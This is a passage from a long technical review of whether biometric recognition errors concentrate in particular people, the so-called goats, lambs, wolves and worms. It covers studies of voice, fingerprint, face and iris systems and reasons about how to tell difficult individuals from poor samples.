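Doddington and colleagues also concluded that goats seemed to affect performance more than lambs or wolves. They were comparing a handful of misses with about 40,000 false matches (10% of 399,462 impostor comparisons). Chance makes rare errors look more concentrated, which biases the comparison towards goats. The 10% FMR is also a thousand times the common target of 1 in 10,000. At a stricter threshold, only the highest impostor scores would produce false matches, and a few lambs and wolves might matter much more.

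The Kruskal-Wallis result is better evidence that goats exist, because it uses every own-match score of the 39 women. It does not show what share of the errors goats cause.

### Speaker or telephone?

Doddington and colleagues warned that some of the differences might not come from the speakers. A woman who usually called on a poor telephone might look like a goat because of the phone. Restricting the data to one microphone type reduces this problem, but handsets of the same type can still differ. The microphone labels were also assigned by software, which analysed the same speech signal that the recognition systems used, according to NIST's plan for the 1999 evaluation. An unusual voice could therefore have affected the label as well as the score.

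A poor template is another possible cause, since the goat test compared all of a woman's test recordings with the same one.

### Zoo plots

Dunstone and Yager (2009), in *Biometric System and Data Analysis*, considered whether a person who is a lamb is also more likely to be a goat. They added four types to the menagerie, each defined by the user's mean score against their own template and their mean score in comparisons with other people. They also published the scheme as a journal article in 2010.

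| Type | Own-match scores | Scores with other people | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | High | Low | Few of either kind |
| Chameleon | High | High | False matches |
| Phantom | Low | Low | False non-matches |
| Worm | Low | High | Both |

A zoo plot shows each user as a point, with own-match performance on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is flipped so that users the system rarely confuses with others are at the top. Doves are in the top right corner, worms in the bottom left, phantoms in the top left and chameleons in the bottom right. "High" and "low" mean the top and bottom quarters of the users tested.

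Because the cut-offs are quarters, almost any plot will have people in its corners. If the two averages are unrelated, the chance of being in the top quarter on both is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16, and the chance is the same for each of the other three corners. A quarter of all users will therefore get one of the four names by chance.

Dunstone and Yager test for this by counting the users in each corner and checking each count against the binomial distribution. In a test with 200 users, each corner should hold 12 or 13 by chance. At the 5% significance level, a type counts as present only if its corner holds at least 21 people, and as unusually rare if it holds five or fewer. In one iris recognition system with more than 200 users, only three or four people were doves or worms, compared with about 25 expected by chance. There were more phantoms than expected, and many had worn glasses when they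 enrolled.

Like the menagerie index, mean scores are useful even when a system makes hardly any errors, but they need not reflect the errors it does make. Every system has a bottom quarter of users, and if the lowest own-match scores are still well above the threshold, even the phantoms will rarely be wrongly rejected.

### How voice examiners use the plots

In forensic voice comparison, an examiner compares a recording of an unknown speaker, such as a threatening phone call, with a recording of a known person. Many examiners report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the speakers are the same person than if they are different people. Before relying on a method, examiners test it on known speakers, and a zoo plot shows which of those speakers the method handles badly.

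In *Zooplots for Speaker Recognition with Tall and Fat Animals*, Alexander, Forth and colleagues recommend choosing speakers recorded under the same conditions, using test and training recordings made at different times, and redrawing the plot when speakers are added to the database. They also draw each speaker's point taller or fatter depending on how much that speaker's scores vary, since variable scores often indicate an underlying problem.

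The 1998 study suggests, among other uses, adjusting the threshold for individuals or groups. Dunstone and Yager advise against individual thresholds in most large systems. Lowering the threshold for a goat, a user the system often fails to recognise, makes it easier for an impostor to pass as that person, and setting it properly takes many genuine samples from each user. Voices and other traits also change with age, so the operator would have to keep adjusting the thresholds.

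A person's place on the plot depends heavily on what the system measures. In *Seeing the trees in the forest*, Lo tested 60 men on four formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, first separately and then together. Twelve (20%) were doves on one formant and worms on another. Only three were in or near a corner group on all four. In *On Hunting Animals of the Biometric Menagerie for Online Signature*, Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti (2016) ran two matching methods on the same 100 people's signatures. The method that compared whole signatures produced many more worms than the one that compared them point by point. The statement "User X is a worm" is therefore incomplete, and Dunstone and Yager ask that the algorithm and the quality of the data be named with it.

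Lo's results also contradict one of their expectations. They could hardly imagine a real application with a significant number of worms, and thought such a case would point to a fundamental failure of the matching algorithm. Using only the fourth formant, Lo found 13 worms among the 60 men. Chance would produce about four on average, and 13 or more less than once in 10,000 tests. The worms were men whose formants were close to the group's average, while many of the doves had unusually high or low ones. A recording of an average voice resembles the speaker's other recordings but also many other people's, so it gives weak evidence whether it is compared with the same speaker or a different one. One formant distinguishes speakers poorly, with an equal error rate (EER) of about 19%. Combining all four lowered the EER to 7.3% and left six worms, which is within the range of chance.

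Lo split a single recording of each man in two and compared the halves, so the study does not show whether any of them would be a worm on another day.

### What newer systems show about individual speakers

Since 1998, speaker recognition has moved from statistical models of a voice's acoustic features to neural networks that turn each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes. Average error rates are now very low on clean recordings. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) lists one system with an EER of 0.34% on the original trials of VoxCeleb1, a widely used benchmark, and 0.99% on a harder set in which the impostors are more like the speakers they are compared with. At 0.34%, each person would have to be compared with their own recordings about 3,000 times to produce an expected ten errors.

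Difficult conditions still cause many more errors. In *OpenSVBench* (2026), the mean equal error rate (EER) of 18 systems was 24.76% on tests involving accents and dialects and 27.36% when the genre of speech changed. These are averages for each condition, and a few speakers could account for much of the error in either one.

Calculating a separate EER for each speaker would not fully solve this. *InterBias-SV* (2026) points out that the EERs of different groups come from different thresholds, whereas a system in use has one threshold for everybody, and recommends comparing groups at a common threshold chosen on other data. The same problem affects individuals. Suppose a phantom scores 50 to 60 against her own template and other people score 10 to 20 against it. Her personal EER is zero, because any threshold between 20 and 50 separates her from everyone else. If the system's threshold is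 65, it rejects her every time. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (2024) compares each speaker's EER with the severity of their speech disorder, so its measure can miss this kind of failure.

Hughes, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring individual speaker behaviour within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system*, tested a neural system on 48 men and 46 women, each with at least three good mobile phone recordings from different days. The overall equal error rate (EER) was 3.03% for the men and 2.61% for the women. They then computed each speaker's log likelihood ratio cost, which, unlike the EER, also counts scores on the wrong scale as errors. It is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 for a system that always reports that the evidence favours neither side. Strong evidence for the wrong answer raises it more than weak evidence for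 the wrong answer does.

Most speakers had costs below 0.2, but about 15% had higher ones, and three or four of each sex had costs of around 0.5 or more. Hughes and colleagues chose 0.2 because the costs rise more steeply from there, and they acknowledge that any cut-off is hard to justify. They compare their result with earlier work by Moez Ajili and colleagues, who found that five of 30 speakers (17%) had costs above 0.2 in an older type of system. The agreement is loose because the earlier figure rests on so few people.

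The man with the highest cost, over 1.2, shows how hard it is to tell a difficult speaker from a difficult recording. Nearly all of the trouble came from one of his three recordings, which was used in two of the three comparisons of his voice with itself. In that call he was talking to his mother, and in the other two to someone his own age. Hughes and colleagues ruled out a labelling mistake and suspect that he changed his way of speaking. If so, the system would do badly again when he spoke that way, but his voice would not be hard to recognise in general. *Speech After Gender* (2024) describes a more extreme case, with speakers who can change their voices a great deal. Systems did worse on them than on standard tests, and even human experts did no better than chance when the voices differed most.

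Hughes and colleagues also removed one class of sounds at a time from the recordings. They found that vowels helped with almost everyone, but that the speakers with the worst results did badly whichever sounds remained. Measures of voice quality, such as breathiness and creakiness, separated some of these speakers well from the others, which suggests that the system missed information in the recordings. A standard correction, which adjusts each score using a set of reference recordings, roughly halved the EER for both sexes. Hughes and colleagues left it out of the speaker-by-speaker analysis because it would have added another source of variation, so the 15% may be lower in a system that uses it.

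They tested only one system, so their results cannot show whether the same people would be difficult for another to recognise. That was one of the research questions of the University of York's *Person-specific automatic speaker recognition* project, which funded the work and ran from 2022 to 2025.

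## Fingerprints: bad prints or people with bad fingers?

Hughes and colleagues had only three recordings of their most difficult speaker, too few to tell whether the difficulty came from his voice or from one phone call. Fingerprint researchers have had far more data per person. In 2005, a team from NIST and the contractor Mitretek used ten sets of prints from each of 6,000 people to check US officials' repeated claim that about 2% of people cannot be fingerprinted.

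### Where the 2% came from

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress told NIST to certify biometrics for checking visa holders. To find out how repeatable fingerprints were, NIST (2002) used an Immigration and Naturalization Service database of index fingerprints from 620,000 people, 100 of whom had 30 prints of each finger. NIST scored each person's 30 prints against one another, which gave 870 scores per person, and compared the average with the scores from comparing different people's prints.

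For 98 people the average was clearly higher than it was between strangers, but for the other two it was barely higher. Their images had good contrast and no blur, but the skin was so worn that no ridges were visible. From these two people and similar cases in a smaller laboratory collection, NIST concluded that about 2% of the general population may be hard to fingerprint.

NIST noted that this agreed with an earlier study by Mitretek, but Mitretek had counted prints rather than people. It found that about 2% of the INS's flat prints (made by pressing the finger down without rolling it) were virtually impossible to match with the FBI's system, which was designed for rolled prints. NIST's summary puts the figure at 2% of the fingers in the INS database, and NIST slides from the same month put it at 2% to 3.5% of people. In March 2003 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified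 that about 2% of the population could not provide good prints.

Hicklin, Watson and Ulery (2005), in *The Myth of Goats*, traced the figure through these documents and objected to treating a share of prints as a share of people. Like the average for the even and uneven systems, a rate of 2% bad prints does not show whether the same people give bad prints every time.

Only the test on 100 people could show that, and it was small. Two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The people were also unusual, because border officers had apprehended them near Mexico and most were manual labourers, whose work wears down the skin. The officers had taken the prints under difficult conditions on scanners that were poor by later standards, and NIST's matcher was only about average. Some failures in the wider database came from labelling errors. NIST found that in some periods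 more than 1.3% of the fingers had the wrong label, and a left finger filed as a right one will fail to match however good the print is.

### Ten sets of prints from 6,000 travellers

Hicklin and colleagues took their data from US-VISIT, the programme that fingerprinted visa holders as they entered the United States. Between January and June 2004 it recorded the left and right index fingers of 4.2 million people. About 6,600 of them had entered at least ten times. The researchers chose 6,000 of these at random, with ten sets of prints for each.

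Two features of the data make it suitable for finding people whose fingerprints are hard to match. It included everyone who entered on a visa except amputees, so nobody was left out because their fingers scanned badly. The researchers also used document numbers, not a matcher, to decide which prints belonged to the same person, so a print that matched nothing stayed in its owner's file.

They ran two of the most accurate matchers from NIST's earlier tests, known only as H and I, and compared every print with the nine others from the same finger, which gave 45 pairs per finger. They called a pair hard to match if its score fell below the threshold at which the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100. That threshold allows 100 times as many false matches as the common target of 1 in 10,000, so a pair that fails it looks hardly more alike than two strangers' prints. They called a pair easy to match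 if it passed at an FMR of 1 in a million.

They then sorted people by how often their pairs were hard to match, separately for each finger and matcher. A finger was always hard if even its best pair was hard, usually hard if its median pair was hard, hard a quarter of the time if its 25th-percentile pair was hard, and hard at least once if its worst pair was hard.

None of the 6,000 people had a finger that was always hard to match, and under 0.05% had one that was usually hard. Between 0.08% and 0.32% had one that was hard a quarter of the time, depending on the finger and the matcher. The study's text gives this figure as under 0.3% in one place and at most 0.2% in another. About 6.3% had a finger that was hard to match at least once, while 77% to 81% of people passed every comparison even at a false match rate of 1 in a million.

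With zero cases in 6,000, the true share of such people could still be as high as about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is far below 2%. Among the 4.2 million people in the database, 0.05% would be 2,100 people and 2% would be 84,000.

### What one bad print does to 45 comparisons

The four categories are easier to interpret as numbers of bad prints. One bad print, like the blurred image in the earlier example, can spoil at most nine of the 45 pairs (20%). Two can spoil 17 (38%), because they share one pair, and three can spoil 24 (53%). So if a bad print fails every comparison, a person who is hard to match a quarter of the time has at least two bad prints out of ten, and a person who is usually hard to match has at least three. A person who is always hard to match has at least nine, since any two good prints would match each other.

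With this, it is possible to estimate what chance would produce if every print had the same probability p of being bad. About 6.3% of people had at least one bad print, so

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.063

which makes p about 0.65%. The share of people with two or more bad prints would then be

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.0018

or 0.18%. That is about 11 of the 6,000, near the middle of the range that Hicklin and colleagues observed. The same calculation works for the scores they report at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, where about 12% of people had at least one failure.

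| Share of a person's pairs that fail | Bad prints needed | People, FMR 1 in 100 | Chance | People, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 6.3–6.4% | – | 11.1–12.8% | – |
| A quarter | 2 | 0.08–0.32% | 0.18% | 0.58–0.82% | 0.7% |
| Half | 3 | 0–0.03% | 0.003% | 0.13–0.22% | 0.02% |
| All | 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the failures therefore look like bad luck with single prints. The exception is the third row at the stricter threshold, where chance would account for one or two people but the study found roughly 8 to 13. These people probably have persistent errors, but they are about one in 600 travellers.

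These estimates are rough, and their weakest assumption is that a bad print fails every comparison. At the lenient threshold, people with any failure failed about a tenth of their comparisons on average, half of what one completely bad print would cause, so a typical bad print evidently matches some of the other nine. Two such prints would often cause less than a quarter of the pairs to fail. Chance would therefore put fewer people in the second row than the table shows, and the real concentration may be somewhat higher than it looks.

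Bad prints also tended to come in pairs. The left index finger was hard to match about 0.7% of the time overall, but 13% of the time when the right index finger from the same visit was hard to match. Wet hands, a dirty scanner, a hurried officer or an error in a document number could affect both fingers at once, and so could worn skin. A second finger makes up for most failures of the first, but both fingers still failed in 0.07% to 0.08% of visits, roughly twenty times more often than if their failures were unrelated.

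Which pairs were hard also depended on the matcher. Matcher H had trouble with 0.6% of pairs and matcher I with 0.7%, but only 0.4% were hard for both. In a few cases, one matcher gave a pair its worst possible rating while the other rated it good enough for an FMR of 1 in 10 million.

### Poor images came from the same people again and again

Hicklin and colleagues also measured image quality, with quite different results. They used NIST Fingerprint Image Quality (NFIQ), a program that rates a print from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by how well it is likely to match. About 2.9% of the prints scored 4 or 5, which counts as poor.

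If these poor prints had fallen at random, about 74% of travellers would have had none among their ten prints of a finger. But about 85% had none, so the poor prints were concentrated in fewer people. Most of them came from 3.3% of the travellers, whereas by chance the 3.3% with the most poor prints would have had about a quarter of the total.

The difference is greater among the worst cases. About 1.2% of people, or some 70 travellers, had a finger with at least five poor prints out of ten. By chance alone, fewer than one person in 100,000 would. About 0.1% of people had a finger whose ten prints were all poor.

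So some people's fingers do scan badly time after time, but those people did not fail repeatedly, because both matchers could usually match a poor print. *Biometric Quality The last 1%* (Tabassi and Grother, 2008) shows an example in which three leading commercial products correctly matched two prints of one finger, both with the worst NFIQ rating. The two prints came from the same session, however, and Tabassi and Grother caution that such prints match unrealistically well.

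### Harder than others, or hard to match at all

A person can be harder to match than others and still be matched reliably. The three users in the menagerie index example had clearly different scores, but the system never rejected any of them.

Hicklin and colleagues point out that Doddington's team defined goats as speakers who are difficult to recognise, but tested only whether some speakers scored lower than others. They think this hardly matters for voices, where error rates were high enough that a low scorer would often fail. It matters a great deal for fingerprints. In the US-VISIT data, the typical score clearly depended on whose finger it was, so a test like the 1998 one would find goats. But nearly all the scores, including those of the low scorers, were far above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in a million.

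How many people are hard to match in the absolute sense depends on the threshold and the matcher. Tightening the threshold from an FMR of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raised the share of people who fail half their comparisons from at most 0.03% to around 0.2%. Hicklin and colleagues expected a matcher that struggled with poor images to have a similar effect, with more goats and failures closer to the pattern in the NFIQ ratings. That may be part of why NIST's 2002 test, which used an average matcher, found that two in 100 people were hard to match.

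### Who the 6,000 travellers were

Anyone who enters the United States ten times in six months is probably a business traveller or a member of a flight crew. Few of these travellers are bricklayers or over 80, and all of them get plenty of practice with the scanner. Hicklin and colleagues urge caution in applying their results to other systems. They expect more hard-to-match prints in systems with more manual workers or elderly people, less careful collection, or less accurate matchers.

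To check whether the frequent travellers resembled other visitors, they drew another 61,996 people at random from the full database, with two sets of prints each, and found nearly the same distribution of scores. At the lenient threshold, 0.6% to 0.75% of comparisons failed for the general group, against 0.5% to 0.73% for the frequent travellers.

This is reassuring about the average, but the general group had only one comparison per finger, so the check cannot show how errors were distributed within that group.

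Six months is also a short time. A finger that scans well at the start will usually scan well at the end, but skin changes with age, illness and years of work.

### The last 1% of samples

The US-VISIT results suggest that an operator should worry more about bad prints than about bad fingers. Tabassi and Grother, both at NIST, tested a commercial matcher on prints from a system in real use. Removing the 1.65% of prints with the lowest quality cut the equal error rate roughly in half, from 0.47% to 0.24%.

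The other half of the failures was harder to remove. If quality ratings predicted failures perfectly, then in a system with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%, removing the worst-rated 1% of samples would eliminate every false non-match. In another of their tests, Tabassi and Grother removed the worst 20%, and the FNMR fell by only about half. With NFIQ, removing 5% achieved the same reduction, and removing more did little. Many failures therefore involve prints that look acceptable. Two clear prints can fail to match if they show different parts of the fingertip, or if the finger pressed and stretched differently on the glass.

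How an operator should handle a poor print depends on its cause, and Tabassi and Grother distinguish four. The finger may have few usable features, for instance because of a scar, which they call poor character. The user may have placed the finger badly. The image may be at fault, for example through low resolution or heavy compression, or the surroundings may be. Taking the print again helps after bad placement but does little for a scarred or worn finger, which needs different processing or a different scanner. An operator can't tell from a single quality number which of the four causes is responsible. For systems that people use often, Tabassi and Grother suggest collecting quality ratings for each user, which would identify those who repeatedly give poor prints.

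A single bad print does the most damage at enrolment, because a faulty template can make its owner fail on every later visit. At the 0.65% rate estimated above, about one traveller in 150 would enrol a given finger with a bad print.

Tabassi returned to the problem 13 years later in *The push towards zero error biometrics* (2021). She was less definite about its size, suggesting that the last 1% might be 0.1% or 10%. But she thought that matchers were approaching their performance limit, so further gains should come from better samples.

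Before NIST studied the concentration of errors, Pankanti, Ratha and Bolle at IBM analysed a large collection of fingerprints in *Structure in errors* (2002) and concluded that a few fingers caused a significant part of the error. This fits both explanations, since one bad image can also give a finger many errors. Even if the fingers themselves are hard to match, the people they belong to may not be. Hicklin and colleagues note that many people have little fingers that are hard to match, but very few have ten fingers that are.

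A few bad prints can also create an apparent difference between groups. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (2022) compares error rates by race and sex. With one commercial matcher, white subjects had a higher error rate than black subjects. The gap would have vanished if 13 of the 9,112 white subjects had scored above the threshold instead of below it. The researchers attribute most such gaps to poor images and found smaller gaps with more accurate matchers. But each subject had only one same-finger score, so the data cannot show whether those 13 people would have failed again.

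### Older people and manual workers

The best evidence that some fingers stay difficult comes from Harvey (2019), *Biometric quality and its impact on template ageing*, which studied a group quite unlike the flight crews. It used prints that 358 people in Canada gave on up to 11 scanners over seven years. Some people enrolled extra fingers when an index finger was injured or would not scan, so the data covered 879 fingers. For each scanner, Harvey set the threshold so that 5% of same-finger comparisons failed, then added up each finger's failures over all visits and scanners.

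Twenty-nine fingers, or 3.3% of the total, accounted for half of the 38,000 false non-matches. That overstates the concentration a little, because Harvey ranked the fingers by number of failures, and these 29 were in more comparisons than most (8.6% of the total). Still, about 29% of their comparisons failed, compared with about 3% for the other 850 fingers. Eight of the 29 failed more than half the time.

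One bad capture cannot explain this. Harvey repeated the ranking for each scanner separately, and 28 of the 29 fingers were among the worst on more than one. The worst finger, the left index finger of a woman born in 1939, ranked among the worst on nine of ten scanners. The 29 fingers belonged to 21 people, eight of whom had two fingers in the group.

Harvey's result and the US-VISIT result are compatible because they answer different questions. Harvey fixed the failure rate at 5%, so each scanner was certain to fail on some fingers, and he found that they were largely the same fingers. Those fingers are harder to match than others, but it is less clear whether they would be hard to match on a good scanner with a lenient threshold. He had to leave out one scanner because he could find no suitable threshold that gave a 5% failure rate.

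Of the 29 fingers, 28 belonged to people born before 1970, who supplied about 60% of all the fingers in the study. Age is probably a real cause, since skin loses elasticity and collects damage over time. But the older participants had also joined in an earlier phase, so they had more chances to fail and would tend to rank higher by number of failures.

Women were also overrepresented, accounting for 23 of the 29 fingers. Harvey calculated that this would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, but his test treated two fingers of the same woman as separate cases. Of the 21 people, 17 were women, which would still happen by chance only about once in 280 times. This agrees with Mitretek's earlier finding, which NIST cited in 2002, that a larger share of women's prints than men's were of poor quality. Harvey leaves open how much of the difference comes from the fingers and how much from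 matching software that its makers may have trained mostly on younger men's prints.

Harvey's data provide little evidence about the effect of manual work. Participants reported how much their hands had been exposed to manual labour or chemicals. People with heavy exposure had two of the 29 fingers, when about three would be expected if exposure made no difference. People with light exposure had 15, about twice as many as expected. Harvey suspects that the categories were not objective enough, and with numbers this small the study could easily have missed a real effect of heavy work.

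Conditions at a clinic are different again. *Implementation of Fingerprint Technology for Unique Patient Matching and Identification* describes a trial at an HIV clinic in western Kenya, where the system failed to recognise 32 of 300 enrolled patients, or 10.7%. The staff noted a reason for each failure:

| Reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| Weak pressure on the scanner | 12 |
| Faded prints | 6 |
| Scars on the thumb | 6 |
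| Scanner did not respond | 5 |
| Low-quality image | 3 |

Faded prints and scars explain 12 of the 32 failures, and would probably cause trouble on another day too. Most of the other failures might have been avoided with some coaching or a working scanner. The trial has only one result per patient, which is too few to check this. The 10.7% failure rate excludes another seven people, 2.3% of those who tried, who could not enrol.

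## Faces and irises: does the same person stay difficult?

Harvey's 29 difficult fingers caused trouble on several scanners, which suggests that the problem was the fingers rather than the captures. This is harder to conclude about a face, because a face can turn, move, age or fall into shadow between photographs.

### Animals in one photo collection

Face researchers began by repeating the 1998 voice study on photographs. In *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, Wittman, Davis and Flynn (2006) ran statistical tests for goats, lambs and wolves on the colour images of FRGC 2.0, a collection made for a face recognition contest, and found all three. Even a cursory comparison of pictures of the people with the most extreme results showed that some images fitted the categories.

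They had used only one set of images and one baseline algorithm, and said that confirming the menagerie would require other images and other algorithms.

Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011), in *Biometric zoos*, asked whether a person who is a goat for algorithm A on photo set X is also a goat for algorithm B on photo set Y. They set out a theoretical framework for what it means for a zoo to generalise, derived a test from it, and ran experiments on two algorithms from FRVT 2006. That evaluation used high-resolution frontal photographs taken under both controlled and uncontrolled lighting (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009, *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*).

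Someone who is a goat for two algorithms on the same photographs may just have a bad photograph. Someone who is a goat for one algorithm on two sets of photographs may have a feature that this algorithm handles badly. Only a person who remains a goat when both the algorithm and the photographs change is likely to be hard to recognise in general.

If a tester labels the worst 100 of 1,000 people as goats in each of two unrelated tests, the two lists will share about ten names by chance.

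### When "lamb" describes a photograph

The evidence on photographs is clearest for lambs. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) examined a measure by Brendan Klare and Anil Jain, who wanted to find people with easily confused faces by looking at their scores against strangers:

uniqueness = (highest score − mean score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If a woman's scores against strangers run from 10 to 50 with a mean of 20, her uniqueness is 30/40, or 0.75. If the mean is 40, so that she resembles most people, it is 0.25. One weakness of the measure is that adding a close lookalike who scores 90 against her in the first example raises her uniqueness to about 0.88, even though that stranger is the one most likely to unlock her phone. According to the 2013 study, some of the measure's instability comes from its use of the highest and lowest scores.

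The researchers computed the uniqueness of 198 people against 2,242 strangers, separately for each of two photo sessions. If uniqueness is a property of the face, the two sets of values should agree. They then degraded the second session's photographs, leaving the strangers' photographs sharp and frontal, and repeated the comparison with two commercial systems and two open-source ones. The table gives the correlation between the two sessions.

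| System | Clean frontal photos | Next camera to either side | Surveillance views | Heaviest blur | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceVACS | 0.68 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.07–0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VeriLook | 0.63 | 0.45–0.54 | 0.04–0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Local Region PCA | 0.45 | 0.11–0.29 | −0.05–0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cohort LDA | 0.43 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Even with clean frontal photographs and the best of the four systems, a person's uniqueness in the first session explains less than half of the variation in the second (0.68 squared is 0.46). With 198 people, a correlation below about 0.14 is indistinguishable from zero, so in surveillance views, uniqueness in the first session barely predicts uniqueness in the second.

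Klare and Jain had reported a correlation of at least 0.92, also with FaceVACS, on a sheriff's office database of 16,000 mug shots. The 2013 study suggests that the difference comes partly from image quality, since mug shots seem to be sharp, frontal and evenly lit. The two results suggest that how much a face resembles other faces is fairly stable as long as the camera, pose and lighting are also stable.

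To rule out identity as a cause, a second experiment compared one generated average face with photographs of 250 people. The researchers then turned or blurred the photographs or added noise to them. The average face's scores against these strangers shifted, and the shifts differed across the four systems. An earlier study by Jeffrey Paone and colleagues had found that people's places in the menagerie change easily with the lighting, though it used only FaceVACS.

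This matters for one use researchers had in mind, setting a stricter threshold for easily confused faces. If the label describes the photograph rather than the person, the system will more often wrongly reject people who happened to have an easily confused picture.

### Current face recognition

These systems date from around 2010, and neural networks have since overtaken them. Image quality still affects accuracy a great deal. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, measures how often a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair. For one modern model, the same-person pair almost always scored higher on easy and medium images, but on severely degraded images it did so only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

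An operator with a fixed threshold will see this as a large number of rejections. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) describes a test in which the threshold was chosen on good photographs and kept unchanged. On badly degraded photographs, only 0.6% to 1.7% of the people who were in the database scored above it. Nearly everyone is a goat under those conditions, so looking for the difficult individuals would be pointless.

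The same work offers indirect evidence about lambs. Its method ignores the threshold and treats a person as enrolled if several matchers return the same top candidate. According to its title, this beats using a threshold, which would be unlikely if different matchers usually picked the same wrong person. Evidently, when one matcher confuses two strangers, another often does not.

*Identities, Not Pairs* (2026), which is about controlling false accepts by person instead of by pair, simulates people who resemble many others, whom it calls hubs. It represents each face as a direction in a 64-dimensional space, and all faces lean slightly towards one common direction. In some runs, 1% or 3% of people lean towards it five times as strongly. These settings imply the following average similarities, on a scale where identical images score 1:

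| Two photographs of | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same person | 0.74 |
| Two hubs | 0.66 |
| A hub and an ordinary person | 0.36 |
| Two ordinary people | 0.20 |

Hubs are therefore confused mainly with one another. If 1% of people are hubs, only 1 in 10,000 random pairs consists of two hubs. But a system set to a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 produces false matches at the same rate, so pairs of hubs could make up a large part of them. A test with 200,000 comparisons between strangers, the number in the simulation, would include about 20 pairs of hubs.

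Whether someone is a lamb also depends on who else is in the database. A man who looks like none of his colleagues may closely resemble someone in a national database. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews work showing that a person's highest scores against strangers rise as a database grows, while scores against the person's own photograph hardly change. In one of these studies, with databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people, accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the database's size, so each doubling reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

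Human review helps least with such pairs. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment in which people found false matches harder to spot as the system's threshold got stricter, because only the closest lookalikes get past a strict one.

None of this shows how a current system's errors are spread across real people, and the large evaluations were not designed to show it. The results tables from NIST's continuing tests of face searches break down false alarms and misses by sex and region of birth, but each group's rate is still an average.

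Even large test sets also produce few false matches at low FMRs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) works through the WebFace260M test set, which has 2,478 people and therefore 3,069,003 possible pairs. A tester should expect about 31 false matches at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and about three at one in a million. Thirty-one false matches can involve at most 62 people, or 2.5% of the total, even if everyone is equally easy to confuse. The test is therefore too small to identify the lambs at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, though it can estimate the average.

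### Twenty-seven lockouts and 24 people

Studies of rightful users have the advantage that failures are more common. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz, 2026) describes a test of a system that keeps checking the user's face after the phone is unlocked. Once a second it looks for a face and updates a trust score, which starts at 1. A good match keeps the score high, and a poor one lowers it. If the system finds no face, the score decays by a factor of e^(−t/60) after t seconds. The phone locks when the score falls below 0.5.

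In supervised sessions with 25 volunteers, the system wrongly locked out the user in two of 150 recordings, both made on a laptop in low light. Twenty-four of the volunteers then recorded themselves on their own phones over a week, making four to eight recordings of five minutes each. The system would have locked out the rightful user in 27 of these 121 recordings, or 22%. The average trust score was 0.65, which drops to the lockout threshold of 0.5 after about 16 seconds without a visible face. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced the lockouts to ten.

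Palmetshofer and colleagues do not say whether the 27 lockouts happened to a few people. The lockouts could have affected as few as four people with eight recordings each, or all 24.

Their data could answer the question, at least roughly. If every recording had the same 22% chance of a lockout and everyone made five recordings, about seven people would have no lockouts by chance, and the five people with the most would have about 12 of the 27. If the top five actually had 20, that would be good evidence that some people are consistently difficult.

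The paper reports that the face was partly hidden or out of view in 21 of the 27 recordings. People covered it with a hand, ate, drank, wore something on their heads or held the phone so that the camera cut off part of the face. Unusual faces are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lockouts. The same users could still be locked out repeatedly, because some people always hold their phones low or play games lying down, and such habits can cause errors as regularly as a worn fingertip.

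### A hundred billion iris comparisons

Iris recognition compares the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. The most widely used method turns this texture into a string of bits called an IrisCode and computes the Hamming distance between two codes, which is the share of bits that disagree. A low distance means a match, the reverse of a similarity score. Codes from different eyes should disagree on about half of their bits.

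In *Searching for doppelgängers*, John Daugman, who developed the method, and Cathryn Downing looked for people whose irises resemble too many others. They used 632,500 IrisCodes from the border system of the United Arab Emirates, taken from people of 152 nationalities whom the country had expelled and wanted to recognise if they returned. They split the list in two and compared every code in one half with every code in the other, about 100 billion comparisons. Because people tilt their heads, the system compares each pair in seven relative rotations and keeps the smallest distance, which lowers the typical distance from 0.5 to about 0.45. Ninety-nine percent of the distances were between 0.4 and 0.5.

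Each of the 316,250 eyes had its own distribution of distances to other people's eyes. If there were many lambs or wolves, these distributions would differ noticeably, but they hardly did. About three-quarters of the eyes had a mean distance between 0.452 and 0.457. We cannot tell lambs from wolves here because the distance between two eyes is the same in both directions.

### Switching off the score normalisation

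The standard software adjusts every distance before reporting it, and this adjustment might have hidden real differences between people or created the few extreme cases.

The adjustment exists because the number of usable bits varies. The software ignores bits hidden by eyelids, eyelashes or reflections, along with the weakest quarter of the signal. Two unrelated codes compared on few bits can agree by luck, just as a short run of coin tosses can come up mostly heads. The software therefore shrinks the gap between the raw distance and 0.5 when it has compared few bits, and widens it when it has compared many:

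adjusted distance = 0.5 − (0.5 − raw distance) × √(n / 911)

Here n is the number of bits compared, and 911 is the typical number. If two codes have a raw distance of 0.33, the corrected distance is also 0.33 when the software compared 911 bits, but rises to 0.39 when it compared only 400, which is much weaker evidence of a match. Someone whose drooping eyelids leave fewer bits to compare might produce many low raw distances but ordinary corrected ones.

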